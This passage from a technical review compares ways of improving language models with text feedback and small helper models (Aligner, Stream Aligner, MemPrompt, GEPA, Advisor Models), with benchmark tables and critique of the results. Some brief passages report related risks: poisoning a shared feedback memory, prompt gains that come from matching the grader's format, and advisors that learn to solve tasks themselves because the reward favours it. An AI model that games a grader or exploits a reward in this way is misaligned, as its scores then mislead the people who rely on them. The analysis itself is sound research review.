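| Llama-3-8B, TofuEval | 9% / 1% | 17% / 1% | 7.5 points | 22.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraChat | 3% / 0% | 14% / 4% | 4.4 points | 23.9 points |
| Llama-2-7B, TofuEval | 7% / 1% | 13% / 4% | 8.2 points | 19.1 points |
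| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 2% / 0% | 7% / 9% | 5.9 points | 21.3 points |
| GPT-4, TofuEval | 19% / 0% | 21% / 2% | 17.2 points | 19.9 points |
| GPT-4, UltraChat | 19% / 0% | 18% / 2% | 5.5 points | 22.8 points |

Critiques clearly helped the finetuned Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B also repaired more summaries with them, but on UltraChat it made more summaries worse than better. GPT-4 improved almost the same number of summaries with critiques as without them.

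The detector's own scores rose more with critiques than without them in every row. These scores probably exaggerate the benefit, because the critiques addressed exactly the sentences the detector had rejected. Without critiques, the rewriter's input didn't identify those sentences.

A number could also identify the sentence, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the rewriter needed feedback in words. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore trained another Llama-3-8B critic to quote only the faulty words, without an explanation or a fix. They gave each critic's output to an untrained Llama-3-8B rewriter. With the full critique, the share of improved summaries rose from 13 to 16 per cent on TofuEval and from 8 to 18 per cent on UltraChat.

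The explanation and suggested fix therefore helped with more than locating the error. But a critic that suggests a fix is already doing part of the rewriting.

These experiments test language feedback as an input, because the rewriters trained with critiques also received critiques at test time, as in self-corrective learning. Both finetuned versions learned from revisions that GPT-4 wrote after reading critiques, so even the version without critiques may have benefited indirectly from language feedback.

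The rewriters usually followed the critiques, unlike many models in the Feedback Friction experiments. In 50 TofuEval summaries that Wadhwa and colleagues checked by hand, the finetuned Llama-3-8B made 96 per cent of the requested corrections on average, GPT-4 made 92 per cent, and Llama-2-7B made 69 per cent. The critiques often asked for a small substitution, which is much easier than solving a mathematics problem after getting it wrong.

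### The delay before the first word

A chatbot normally shows its answer as it writes. With Aligner, the user sees nothing until the base model has finished its draft and the rewriter has started. If the base model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token draft adds ten seconds of waiting. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) presents this delay as a major drawback of Aligner, especially for long answers.

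*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortened the delay by correcting one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the small model copies or corrects it, and the base model continues from the corrected version. The first words can appear after one sentence, and Lou and colleagues found that Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first token.

This also changes which parts of the answer each model writes. If a solution goes wrong in its second step, the small model may need to correct only that step, because the base model can then finish the calculation. A 2B Stream Aligner raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 6.1 points on school mathematics problems. An 8B version raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's by 3.5 points.

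The safety results are less stable. Lou and colleagues report that, in round 7 of correction, a 2B Stream Aligner improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2 per cent and its harmlessness by 36.0 per cent, measured with the same kind of score as Aligner's. The harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven earlier rounds they report, falling as low as −32.7 per cent. By round 10, the helpfulness score had fallen to +9.9 per cent, which they attribute to wordy answers.

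Stream Aligner needs the base model to continue from text that another model has edited. With a closed model, this is possible only if the provider's interface allows it.

The Residual Alignment Model, the alternative in the importance-sampling paper, works at the level of tokens. At each step, the base model proposes several candidates for the next token, and a small model chooses between them with weights from its own predictions. In effect, this multiplies the two models' probabilities:

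p(next token) ∝ p₀(next token) · q_θ(next token)

Suppose the base model gives "print" a probability of 0.8 and "divide" 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the system chooses "divide" about 69 per cent of the time. The delay is minimal, but the models must share a vocabulary, and their probabilities must be combined at every token. Like proxy-tuning, the method therefore isn't suitable for a closed model that returns only text.

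### Unfamiliar drafts

A rewriter can encounter unfamiliar drafts as well as unfamiliar questions. The importance-sampling paper reports tests of this problem with newly trained Aligners, which have 1 billion weights for Llama base models and 3 billion for Qwen ones. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the output to a reference answer.

| Base model and test | Alone | With Aligner | With the Residual Alignment Model |
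|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, summaries | 54.04% | 36.35% | 56.30% |
| Llama3.1-8B, helpfulness | 69.51% | 57.12% | 73.58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, summaries | 53.67% | 50.05% | 56.45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, helpfulness | 74.25% | 58.02% | 74.75% |

(All four base models had already been through finetuning for their task.)

Every Aligner in the table made its base model worse. On the helpfulness test, this may be partly because each training pair consisted of an answer that people had rejected and one they had preferred, so the rewriter learned that its draft was always the worse answer. The test drafts came from models already trained on people's preferences, so many were good. The rewriter may also have been too small to write answers as good as the ones it replaced.

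These results come from the developers of a competing method, and most of Ji and colleagues' Aligners were larger. Ji and colleagues also used different training data, in which the better answer was an edited version of the draft. Their 7B Aligner slightly raised GPT-4's scores even on unfamiliar tasks, by 1.9 per cent on programming, 0.7 per cent on general knowledge and 0.1 per cent on mathematics.

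Ji and colleagues suggest that Aligner tends to copy the large model's answer when it meets an unfamiliar task. That would explain why it did little harm on such tasks, but copying an answer also leaves its errors uncorrected. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that Stream Aligner, which also relies on small models, has trouble with extremely unfamiliar inputs.

### Errors in answers that were already right

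Aligner's negative scores show that it sometimes made good answers worse. The 7B version made three open models less helpful on HarmfulQA, and all three sizes slightly lowered GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA. Ji and colleagues don't report how often Aligner damaged a good answer, because their main scores combine wins and losses.

Training a rewriter to copy is one protection, but the rewriter must still learn to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Ji and colleagues found some evidence that Aligner does learn this. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that controls how much it edits. Strengthening or weakening the pattern moved the output between a near-copy and a heavy revision, and the early layers seemed to set the amount of editing according to the quality of the draft.

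Wadhwa and colleagues instead use a separate detector to make the decision. A small critic may need one. When they trained critics on both correct and faulty sentences without a detector, the critics learned to write "no error" almost every time and missed 99 per cent of the faulty sentences that people had identified. With the detector, the same models described the right error in 58 per cent of those sentences and missed 36 per cent.

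A detector also limits what the system can repair, because the errors it misses never reach the critic. GPT-4 found the right error in 76 per cent of the faulty sentences without the detector but only 61 per cent with it. Summaries that the detector flags can still be revised badly, as happened with the finetuned Llama-2-7B on UltraChat.

### Rewriting the replies of agents

By 2026, models often worked on a task for many steps before replying to the person who requested it. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan et al., 2026) studied replies from eight such agents in simulated research and business projects. The paper counted a reply as a failure if it was in the wrong language, if it didn't answer the request, or if the person couldn't understand it from what they had already seen.

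Of 480 replies, 54 per cent failed. Many used names that the agent had invented during its work or referred to documents that the person had never seen. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 cited "R07", the label under which it had found a research paper. A correct result can be useless if the person who asked for it can't tell what such labels mean.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, to rewrite an agent's replies, without training it for this task. The model received the request, the agent's reply and the full record of the agent's work. The prompt required it to answer the latest message first, report what the agent had done and found, and define every name new to the reader.

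| Agent | Original replies that failed | With a requirements message to the agent | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | not reported here | 13% |
| All eight agents | 52% | 43% | 36% |

These figures come from 256 replies, or 32 per agent if the sample was evenly divided. That would mean the rewriter reduced failures from 23 to 15 for Claude Opus 5 and from 8 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average across all eight agents is more reliable than either agent's result.

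A language model judged these replies, but people confirmed the improvement. At 83 points in the projects, five annotators read either the original or the rewritten reply without knowing which version they had. The failure rate was 52 per cent with the original replies and 32 per cent with the rewritten ones. Rewriting for clarity also reduced errors and omissions from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply, according to a model that checked the replies against the work record.

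The rewriter could define "R07" because it had the record of the agent's work. With only the reply, it would have had to guess what the label meant or remove it.

The middle column shows the results without a rewriter, when the agent received the same requirements just before it wrote its reply. This accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained for Claude Opus 5 and about half of the average gain, and it reduced errors and omissions further, to 1.07 per reply. Telling the agent only that the person hadn't seen its work had little effect. A rewriter is therefore most useful when the reply already exists or the user can't change the agent's prompt.

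## MemPrompt and GEPA: keeping feedback as text instead of weights

A system can also learn from feedback without training any model, by storing the feedback as text and adding it to the base model's prompt when a similar task comes up. This works with closed models, and people can read, change or delete what the system has learned.

### MemPrompt: storing a correction for later questions

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) adds such a memory to GPT-3. In the paper's main example, a user asks which word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and MemPrompt stores this comment with the question. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", MemPrompt finds the earlier question and adds the comment to the prompt. GPT-3 then gives the synonym "amazed".

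GPT-3 generates its interpretation of each question along with the answer. A user who wants a synonym for "good" but sees the word "homophone" can therefore correct the misunderstanding without knowing any synonyms.

MemPrompt adds a comment only if the new question is similar enough to a stored one. Similarity is easy to detect between questions about words, which tend to share their phrasing, but harder to detect between moral questions. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you're studying when you're at a party both involve lying to authority, but descriptions of them have few words in common. For moral questions, another language model first predicts the comment, and MemPrompt looks for stored comments close to the prediction. On one set of moral questions, this raised the score from 38.5 to 45.2 per cent.

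| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent comments in every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, antonyms and other word relations | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral questions, comment names a category | 48.3% | – | 60.0% |
| Moral questions, comment in free text | 34.4% | – | 45.2% |

For the two word tasks, the scores measure how often GPT-3 understood the question. Madaan and colleagues found that when it understood, it almost always answered correctly. Putting recent comments in every prompt worked as well as retrieval for unscrambling, but it cost about three times as much and can't continue once the prompt is full.

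The experiments simulated users with a program that took its comments from the datasets, so the comments were always accurate. Real users make mistakes, and Madaan and colleagues warn that a hostile user could plant harmful comments in a shared memory.

The word-relation questions had only five possible interpretations. A verdict of "wrong" would rule out one, while the comment identifies the right one. But a user could give the same information by picking from a menu of five, so this result depends on how much the feedback specifies, as with the combination lock.

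### Learning to Repair: a corrector that reads stored comments

MemPrompt relies on the base model to act on a comment. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) trained a corrector to do this instead. Their base model, proScript, lists the steps for reaching a goal and the order they must happen in. Its plan for seeing an alligator allows "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" to happen in either order. When a user comments, "Get in a car before driving", the corrector turns this into an edit that puts getting in the car first.

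Tandon and colleagues asked crowdworkers to explain each error as they would to a five-year-old, which produced general comments that could apply to other plans. The corrector trained on 843 examples, each with a faulty plan, a comment and the correct edit. The language feedback was an input to the corrector, and the edit was the training signal. Like proScript, the corrector is a version of T5 with 11 billion weights.

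The table shows how often the corrector's edit exactly matched the reference edit.

| Test plans | No comment | Comment recalled from a similar plan | Comment on this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 original plans | 3.5% | – | 38.6% |
| 72 altered plans | 6.9% | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Because exact matching is strict, Tandon and colleagues read 50 of the edits it had rejected and estimated that about 70 per cent of all edits on the original plans were acceptable. When the corrector received a comment about an unrelated plan, its match rate was only 3 per cent, so it did depend on what the comment said.

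To test the memory, Tandon and colleagues changed details in 72 of the plans, such as replacing a bus with a train, but kept the errors the same. Comments on the original plans helped with the altered ones, but the improvement was only about seven plans, from five to twelve. Because the errors were the same, the test doesn't show how the corrector would handle a new kind of error, for which the memory has no suitable comment.

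### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

MemPrompt stores each comment separately, so its memory keeps growing. Prompt optimisers instead turn the lessons from many attempts into one set of instructions. In TextGrad, an early example, one language model call criticises a prompt's failures and another uses the criticism to revise the prompt. *RLPE* (2026), which trains advisors on rewards, uses TextGrad and a newer method, GEPA, as baselines.

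Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser for systems that may call a language model several times, with a different prompt each time. One run is one attempt by the whole system at one task, including its evaluation. The trace is the text that this produces, such as the model's reasoning, its searches and their results. GEPA works as follows:

1. GEPA chooses a candidate from a pool. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system, and at first the pool contains only the original set.
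2. The system attempts three training tasks with these prompts. GEPA collects the traces, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads all of this and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The system attempts the same three tasks again. If the score improves, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a larger set of validation tasks.
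5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Always choosing the candidate with the best average would be simpler, but the search could then get stuck refining a single approach. GEPA keeps a varied set of candidates by looking at each validation task separately. Suppose, with invented scores, that the pool contains three candidates:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Chance of selection |
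|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

GEPA drops candidate C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. A has the top score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA selects them in a three-to-two ratio. B has a lower average, but it is the only candidate that solves task 4, and a later rewrite may build on whatever makes it work.

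GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. "Genetic" refers to this evolution of candidates, and "Pareto" to the rule for keeping them. An optional step, Merge, combines prompts from two candidates that have improved different parts of the system.

### Why a trace can teach more than a score

One of the test systems answers questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The original prompt for its second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini tells it to look for what the first search missed. It adds that if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

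A score of 0 doesn't show why a search failed, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every search fails. A trace shows the model's query and the articles that the search returned, and the evaluator lists the articles still missing. With this text, a language model can work out from a single failure that the query was too narrow.

GEPA uses the language model's extensive knowledge of parishes, regions and searches to turn one case into a general rule. The rule takes full effect as soon as it enters the prompt, whereas a policy-gradient update changes the probabilities only slightly. The rule may be wrong, so GEPA still needs scores to test it.

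### GEPA's comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B as the base model. GRPO trained the model's weights for 24,000 runs on each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
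| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the runs. The abstract's claim of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. That figure excludes GEPA's later runs, which found no better prompt. GEPA's gain on IFBench was also small, at 1.7 points, or five of the 294 test questions, and GRPO made the model slightly worse.

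However, GEPA uses most of its runs to validate candidate prompts. Agrawal and colleagues report that it learned from only 79 to 737 runs per task before reaching its best prompt.

Nearly all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA leads by an average of only 0.7 points, and it trails by six points on AIME. HotpotQA and HoVer are the two tasks in which the evaluator uses an answer key to list the relevant articles that the system failed to find. A score could show only how many were missing. In PUPA, the evaluator gives just two numbers, one for answer quality and one for leaked information. GEPA still beat GRPO by five points there, so it can do well without comments from the evaluator, although it also had access to the traces.

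GEPA also works with closed models. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.03 to 65.22, compared with 59.14 for TextGrad, at a total cost of $86.

### Prompts, weights and the kind of feedback

GRPO learns from a numerical reward and stores the result in weights, while GEPA learns from text and stores the result in a prompt, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the feedback. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three reasons one such method might perform better: the behaviour it can produce, how efficiently it finds that behaviour, and the information in its feedback.

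A prompt can specify how a model should use the skills it has, but it is a poor way to give the model new ones. This fits the results. The original HotpotQA prompt barely explained the task, and a few sentences could fix that. On AIME, the task needs no explanation, and training the weights seems to help more than changing the prompt. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two approaches, alternating between rounds of GEPA and GRPO to improve both the prompt and the weights.

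The methods also need different budgets. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of runs for GRPO, so 24,000 may have been too few. They tried several settings by hand, and on a version of HoVer they found a similar gap when GRPO trained all the weights instead of the small set that LoRA adjusts. But GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so it may have been far from its best. Their description also doesn't make clear how often the weights were updated. GRPO combined the gradients from 20 steps before each update, so the weights changed only 25 times if these were full training steps, or about 1,200 times if each step was a single attempt.

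Comparing GEPA with other methods that produce a prompt is a better test of the feedback. MIPROv2 has a language model propose instructions and worked examples, then uses scores to find the best combination. Agrawal and colleagues gave it about the same number of runs as GEPA. They also tested a version of GEPA that always rewrites the candidate prompt with the best average score. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, HoVer, PUPA and IFBench, the four tasks on which they tested this version.

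| Method | What it learns from | What it changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.84 |
| GRPO | Scores | Weights | 51.14 |
| MIPROv2 | Scores | Prompt | 55.11 |
| GEPA, always rewriting the best candidate | Traces, feedback and scores | Prompt | 54.89 |
| GEPA | Traces, feedback and scores | Prompt | 61.28 |

MIPROv2, which uses no written feedback, beat GRPO by four points. So on these tasks, a good part of GEPA's lead over GRPO could come from changing the prompt instead of the weights. Without its method of keeping varied candidates, GEPA did no better than MIPROv2. Similarly, TextGrad beat MIPROv2 by only half a point with GPT-4.1 Mini, even though Agrawal and colleagues gave it the same scores and written feedback as GEPA, except for comments on individual parts of the system.

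The language feedback may still be essential to GEPA's success, because varied candidate prompts help little if the rewrites are poor. MIPROv2 also puts worked examples in the prompt, so it isn't a perfect control. A direct test would keep GEPA's search but give the rewriting model only the old prompt and its score.

*p1* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of language feedback by comparing GEPA with reinforcement learning that also searches for a better prompt and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The two methods performed about equally well on IFBench, and both scored close to the untrained model on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning did improve the mathematics scores when it trained on only a few carefully chosen problems, and GEPA did not match this improvement when given the same problems. In these tests, learning from language feedback had no clear advantage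 over learning from a reward.

### Independent tests from 2026

In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran GEPA to study its optional Merge step. Their runs without Merge show how much the results vary, because they repeated each one with three random seeds. Three of their tasks were also in the original GEPA experiments.

| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini, original | GPT-4.1 Mini, rerun | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, rerun |
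|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.0 | 58.2 ± 4.0 | 62.3 | 51.9 ± 4.0 |
| IFBench | 52.7 | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 38.6 | 34.4 ± 2.2 |
| HoVer | 51.7 | 46.2 ± 2.1 | 52.3 | 44.4 ± 3.0 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations between seeds.)

All six scores are 3 to 11 points lower than the original ones. For Qwen3-8B, this may be because Zhao and colleagues switched off its thinking mode to save computation. That can't explain the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average on HoVer was no higher than the 46.33 that Agrawal and colleagues measured before any optimisation. The starting scores may have differed too, so lower final scores don't necessarily mean smaller gains.

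GEPA's leads over GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer are likely to be real, since even the lower Qwen3-8B scores exceed GRPO's published 43.33 and 38.67. The lead on IFBench is less certain, because the original 2.7 points is about the size of the variation between seeds, and the rerun scored below GRPO.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA helps when the original prompt leaves out something an instruction can supply. In one optimisation run, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. Much of the gain therefore came from writing answers in the form the grader accepted, rather than from better mathematics.

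GEPA may not improve a prompt that is already good. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival optimiser, started GEPA from prompts that a competent person might write after briefly studying each task. GEPA kept adding minor rules, which made the prompts longer but not more accurate. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested GEPA on getting Qwen3-8B to approve of a user's actions in the same cases as people did. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found an instruction better than the original.

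Gains can also shrink on new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes research reports, with 240 runs, which is very few by the standards of reinforcement learning. The reward rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks that GEPA used to choose its prompts, but by 0.079 on 500 new tasks about other topics. The smaller gain was still statistically significant.

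For users of closed models, it also matters whether a prompt still works when the base model changes. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with Qwen3-8B and then gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini. They raised its average by 9.0 points, while prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found much weaker transfer on algebra and science questions. GEPA's prompt worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to optimise it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten prompt on both tests.

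## Advisor Models: small advisors trained on rewards alone

GEPA writes one prompt and uses it for every task. An advisor can write different guidance for each task, but this requires running a second model every time. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to do this using only a numerical reward, a method they call Advisor Models. Their advisors beat GEPA on both specialised tasks where they compared the two. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and some of its results changed in later versions.

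RL4F first trained its critic to imitate written critiques, then trained it with a numerical reward. Advisor Models skips the imitation step, so it tests whether a reward is enough by itself.

### Three ways to give advice

In the two-step form, the advisor reads the task and writes advice, then the base model reads the task and the advice and answers. Asawa and colleagues used this form for translation and for learning people's preferences.

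In the three-step form, the base model answers first, the advisor acts as a critic and writes advice on the attempt, and the base model revises its answer. Asawa and colleagues found that this worked better on complex tasks, because the advisor only has to check an existing answer and is less likely to mislead the base model. They used it for tax calculations.

The multi-turn form is for agents that take many actions. The advisor gives advice at the start, then reads what the agent has done and advises again. In the software experiments, it gave new advice after every five actions. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to request advice, but frontier models rarely requested it.

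All three forms train the same way. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for a task, the base model acts on each, and GRPO compares the scores of the results. The base model only has to return text, so an ordinary API is enough.

The main expense is calling the base model. Training with 20 passes through 200 examples and eight attempts at each example per pass takes 32,000 calls. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini, and used the finished advisors with frontier models. In the 2025 version of the paper, about 64,000 calls to a cheap model cost on the order of $10.

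Averaging the reward over several answers generated with the same advice, as RCO does for critiques, would reduce noise, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive because it multiplies the number of calls.

### Learning a hidden preference from a score

In one experiment, the advisor had to learn how long a review each person wanted. It saw the person's name and the request, but not the preferred length. Matei, for example, wanted reviews of 10 words. For his review of *Frankenstein*, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words before training and 8 to 10 after.

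The reward depends on the review's length L and the preferred length P:

R = 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

Suppose that four pieces of advice for Matei lead to reviews of these invented lengths:

| Length of the review | Reward | Advantage of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 550 words | 0.02 | −0.78 |
| 200 words | 0.05 | −0.68 |
| 50 words | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| 12 words | 0.83 | +1.69 |

GRPO makes the advice that led to the 12-word review more likely and the other advice in the group less likely. Over many such groups, the advisor learns to associate Matei's name with very short reviews.

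This reward contains more information than GRPO uses. For a review that is too long, the formula simplifies to P / L, so a learner that knew the formula could find Matei's exact preferred length from one such review by multiplying its length by its reward. GRPO only compares the rewards for different advice within a group.

Asawa and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 100 people, each with a randomly chosen preferred review length between 10 and 1,000 words. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone and 0.85 with the trained advisor. The advisor went through ten training requests per person ten times, making eight attempts at each request every time, for a total of about 800 scored reviews per person. Matei could have conveyed his preference by saying "about 10 words, please" once, and a memory like MemPrompt's could have stored the comment under his name.

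The experiment also included a fixed prompt that gave GPT-4o mini everyone's preferences. It scored only 0.63, apparently because the model couldn't apply the preferences to the right person. An optimiser that produces a single prompt would have had difficulty here whether it learned from rewards or from natural language feedback.

With GPT-5 as the base model, advisors earned 85 to 100 per cent of the possible reward across three preference tasks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for fixed prompts.

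### Taxes and Kalamang

For a more specialised test, Asawa and colleagues used RuleArena Taxes, in which a model uses a person's tax profile and the filing instructions to calculate what the person owes or is owed. They trained on 75 of the 100 easiest problems and tested on the other 25. The reward was 1 for the right amount and 0 for anything else.

They also tested translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very little text for models to learn from. The base model received each sentence together with translations of similar fragments. The reward was chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference. This task had 200 training and 50 test examples.

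| Method | Taxes, GPT-4.1 mini | Kalamang (chrF), GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 64.8% | 33.1 |
| Untrained advisor | 52.0% | 33.2 |
| GEPA | 58.4% | 33.0 |
| Trained advisor | 76.8% | 45.8 |

(An expert human translator scored 51.6 on Kalamang.)

The gains in both tasks came from training the advisor. The untrained advisor lowered the tax score by almost 13 points, so a small model's advice can hurt performance when the model hasn't been trained to give useful advice.

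The tax test has only 25 problems, however, so the trained advisor's 12-point gain over GPT-4.1 mini amounts to an average of three more problems per run. All four scores are multiples of 0.8, which would fit five runs over the test. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of randomness in the models' answers, but it doesn't make the 25 problems more representative.

GEPA's tax score of 58.4 per cent is also odd, because it is lower than the base model's alone. GEPA keeps its starting prompt as a candidate, so it should return a worse prompt only if that prompt happened to do better on its validation examples. It may also have started from a different prompt from the one the base model was given. Either way, GEPA's score is a weak baseline, so the trained advisor's 12-point lead over the unaided model is more informative than its 18-point lead over GEPA.

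The advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini then raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent on taxes. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-5 instead, which rose from 31.2 to 53.6 per cent, the 71 per cent improvement given in the abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor*. Asawa and colleagues couldn't explain why GPT-5 did so badly, and even with the advisor it scored lower than GPT-4.1 mini alone. The GPT-5.2 result, a relative gain of 27 per cent, is more convincing because the base model was already fairly good at the task.

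On Kalamang, the benefit shrank as the base model improved:

| Base model | Alone | With the advisor trained on GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

The base models start 13 points apart and finish within three points of each other. As with self-corrective learning on GPT-3, the corrector's own knowledge may limit the final scores.

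### Fewer steps in software tasks

In the software experiment, an agent fixed bugs in Tenacity, a Python library, and the advisor tried to make it finish in fewer steps. A failed fix earned 0. A successful one earned

R = 0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40

so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75 and a fix in 14 steps earned 0.825. Solving the problem was worth far more than saving a few steps.

Asawa and colleagues started with 100 training problems and kept the 56 that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved at least once in five attempts, since GRPO gets little training signal from problems that the model almost always fails. The table shows the results on 49 test problems.

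| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Problems solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Untrained advisor | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| Trained advisor | 61.2% | 14.4 |

The untrained advisor, whose prompt asked for efficiency, saved more than five steps but solved fewer problems. Training recovered the lost accuracy and kept most of the saving. Training also made the advice more concrete. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a long general plan, while the trained one gave a command that searches the code for that word.

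The trained advisor reduced the number of steps Gemini 2.5 Flash took by 24.6 per cent. The abstract gives this figure for Gemini 3 Pro, but in the body of the paper, Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 to 26.3 steps, a 17 per cent reduction, while solving about as many problems as before. GPT-5 took only 8.1 steps without the advisor and one fewer with it.

Asawa and colleagues didn't run GEPA on this task, because of the cost and because they considered it poorly suited to tasks with many turns. Instead, they prompted the agent to be more efficient, which made no significant difference. GEPA's *gskill* applies reflection to coding agents, using test output and records of their work on similar problems, so a comparison with GEPA is feasible.

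### When the advisor does the task itself

The advisor didn't improve the base model's accuracy on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues suggest that an advisor can supply specific facts the base model lacks, but has trouble teaching general reasoning. A rule about tax forms or the meaning of a Kalamang word can help with many test problems, but a mathematics problem mostly needs its own chain of steps, which a small advisor may be worse at finding than the base model.

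But an advisor can improve mathematics scores in other conditions. In *ExecTune*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) used the Advisor Models recipe to train Qwen3-1.7B as an advisor for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.89 to 84.61 per cent. GSM8K is easier than MATH-500, and Qwen3-1.7B on its own scored 73.39 per cent on GSM8K, slightly more than Haiku did.

The 2025 version of *How to Train Your Advisor* reports that some advisors learned to put answers in their advice. In mathematics and tax problems, the advisor often solved the whole problem, and the base model repeated the solution or changed it slightly. In Kalamang translation, the advisor offered several complete translations for the base model to choose from. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising". The reward encourages this behavior, as RL4F's reward does in critics.

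Over-advising isn't necessarily a problem for a user who only wants better answers, but it changes what the scores measure. If the advisor has become a good Kalamang translator, much of the gain comes from training a small translator, and the base model may not contribute much. Testing the trained advisor by itself would show how much of the gain it accounts for, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

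Asawa and colleagues compared advising with training the base model directly. This required open models, so they trained Qwen2.5-3B to advise Qwen2.5-7B on Kalamang, and separately trained Qwen2.5-7B itself with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Kalamang (chrF) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.17 |
| Trained 3B advisor with fixed 7B model | 38.98 |
| 7B model trained directly | 42.38 |

The advisor achieved about 70 per cent of the gain from direct training. Its smaller size may explain some of the shortfall, since direct training adjusted a model more than twice as large. Both scores were still rising when training stopped. In this case, someone with access to the weights would do better to train the 7B model directly, which also avoids running a second model for every sentence.

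Keeping the base model fixed protects its other abilities. Asawa and colleagues used an advisor trained on review length with a frontier model on mathematics, translation and code. The irrelevant advice caused no measurable drop in performance.

### What the lead over GEPA shows

Advisor Models learned useful advice without any language feedback, so such feedback isn't necessary for training an advisor. But Advisor Models also differs from GEPA in where it stores what it learns, as GRPO does, so comparing the two doesn't show that learning from rewards works better than reflecting in words. The advisor could also write new advice for each task, while GEPA had to fit everything into one prompt. This difference can matter a lot, since even a prompt with all the right preferences failed in the experiment with 100 people.

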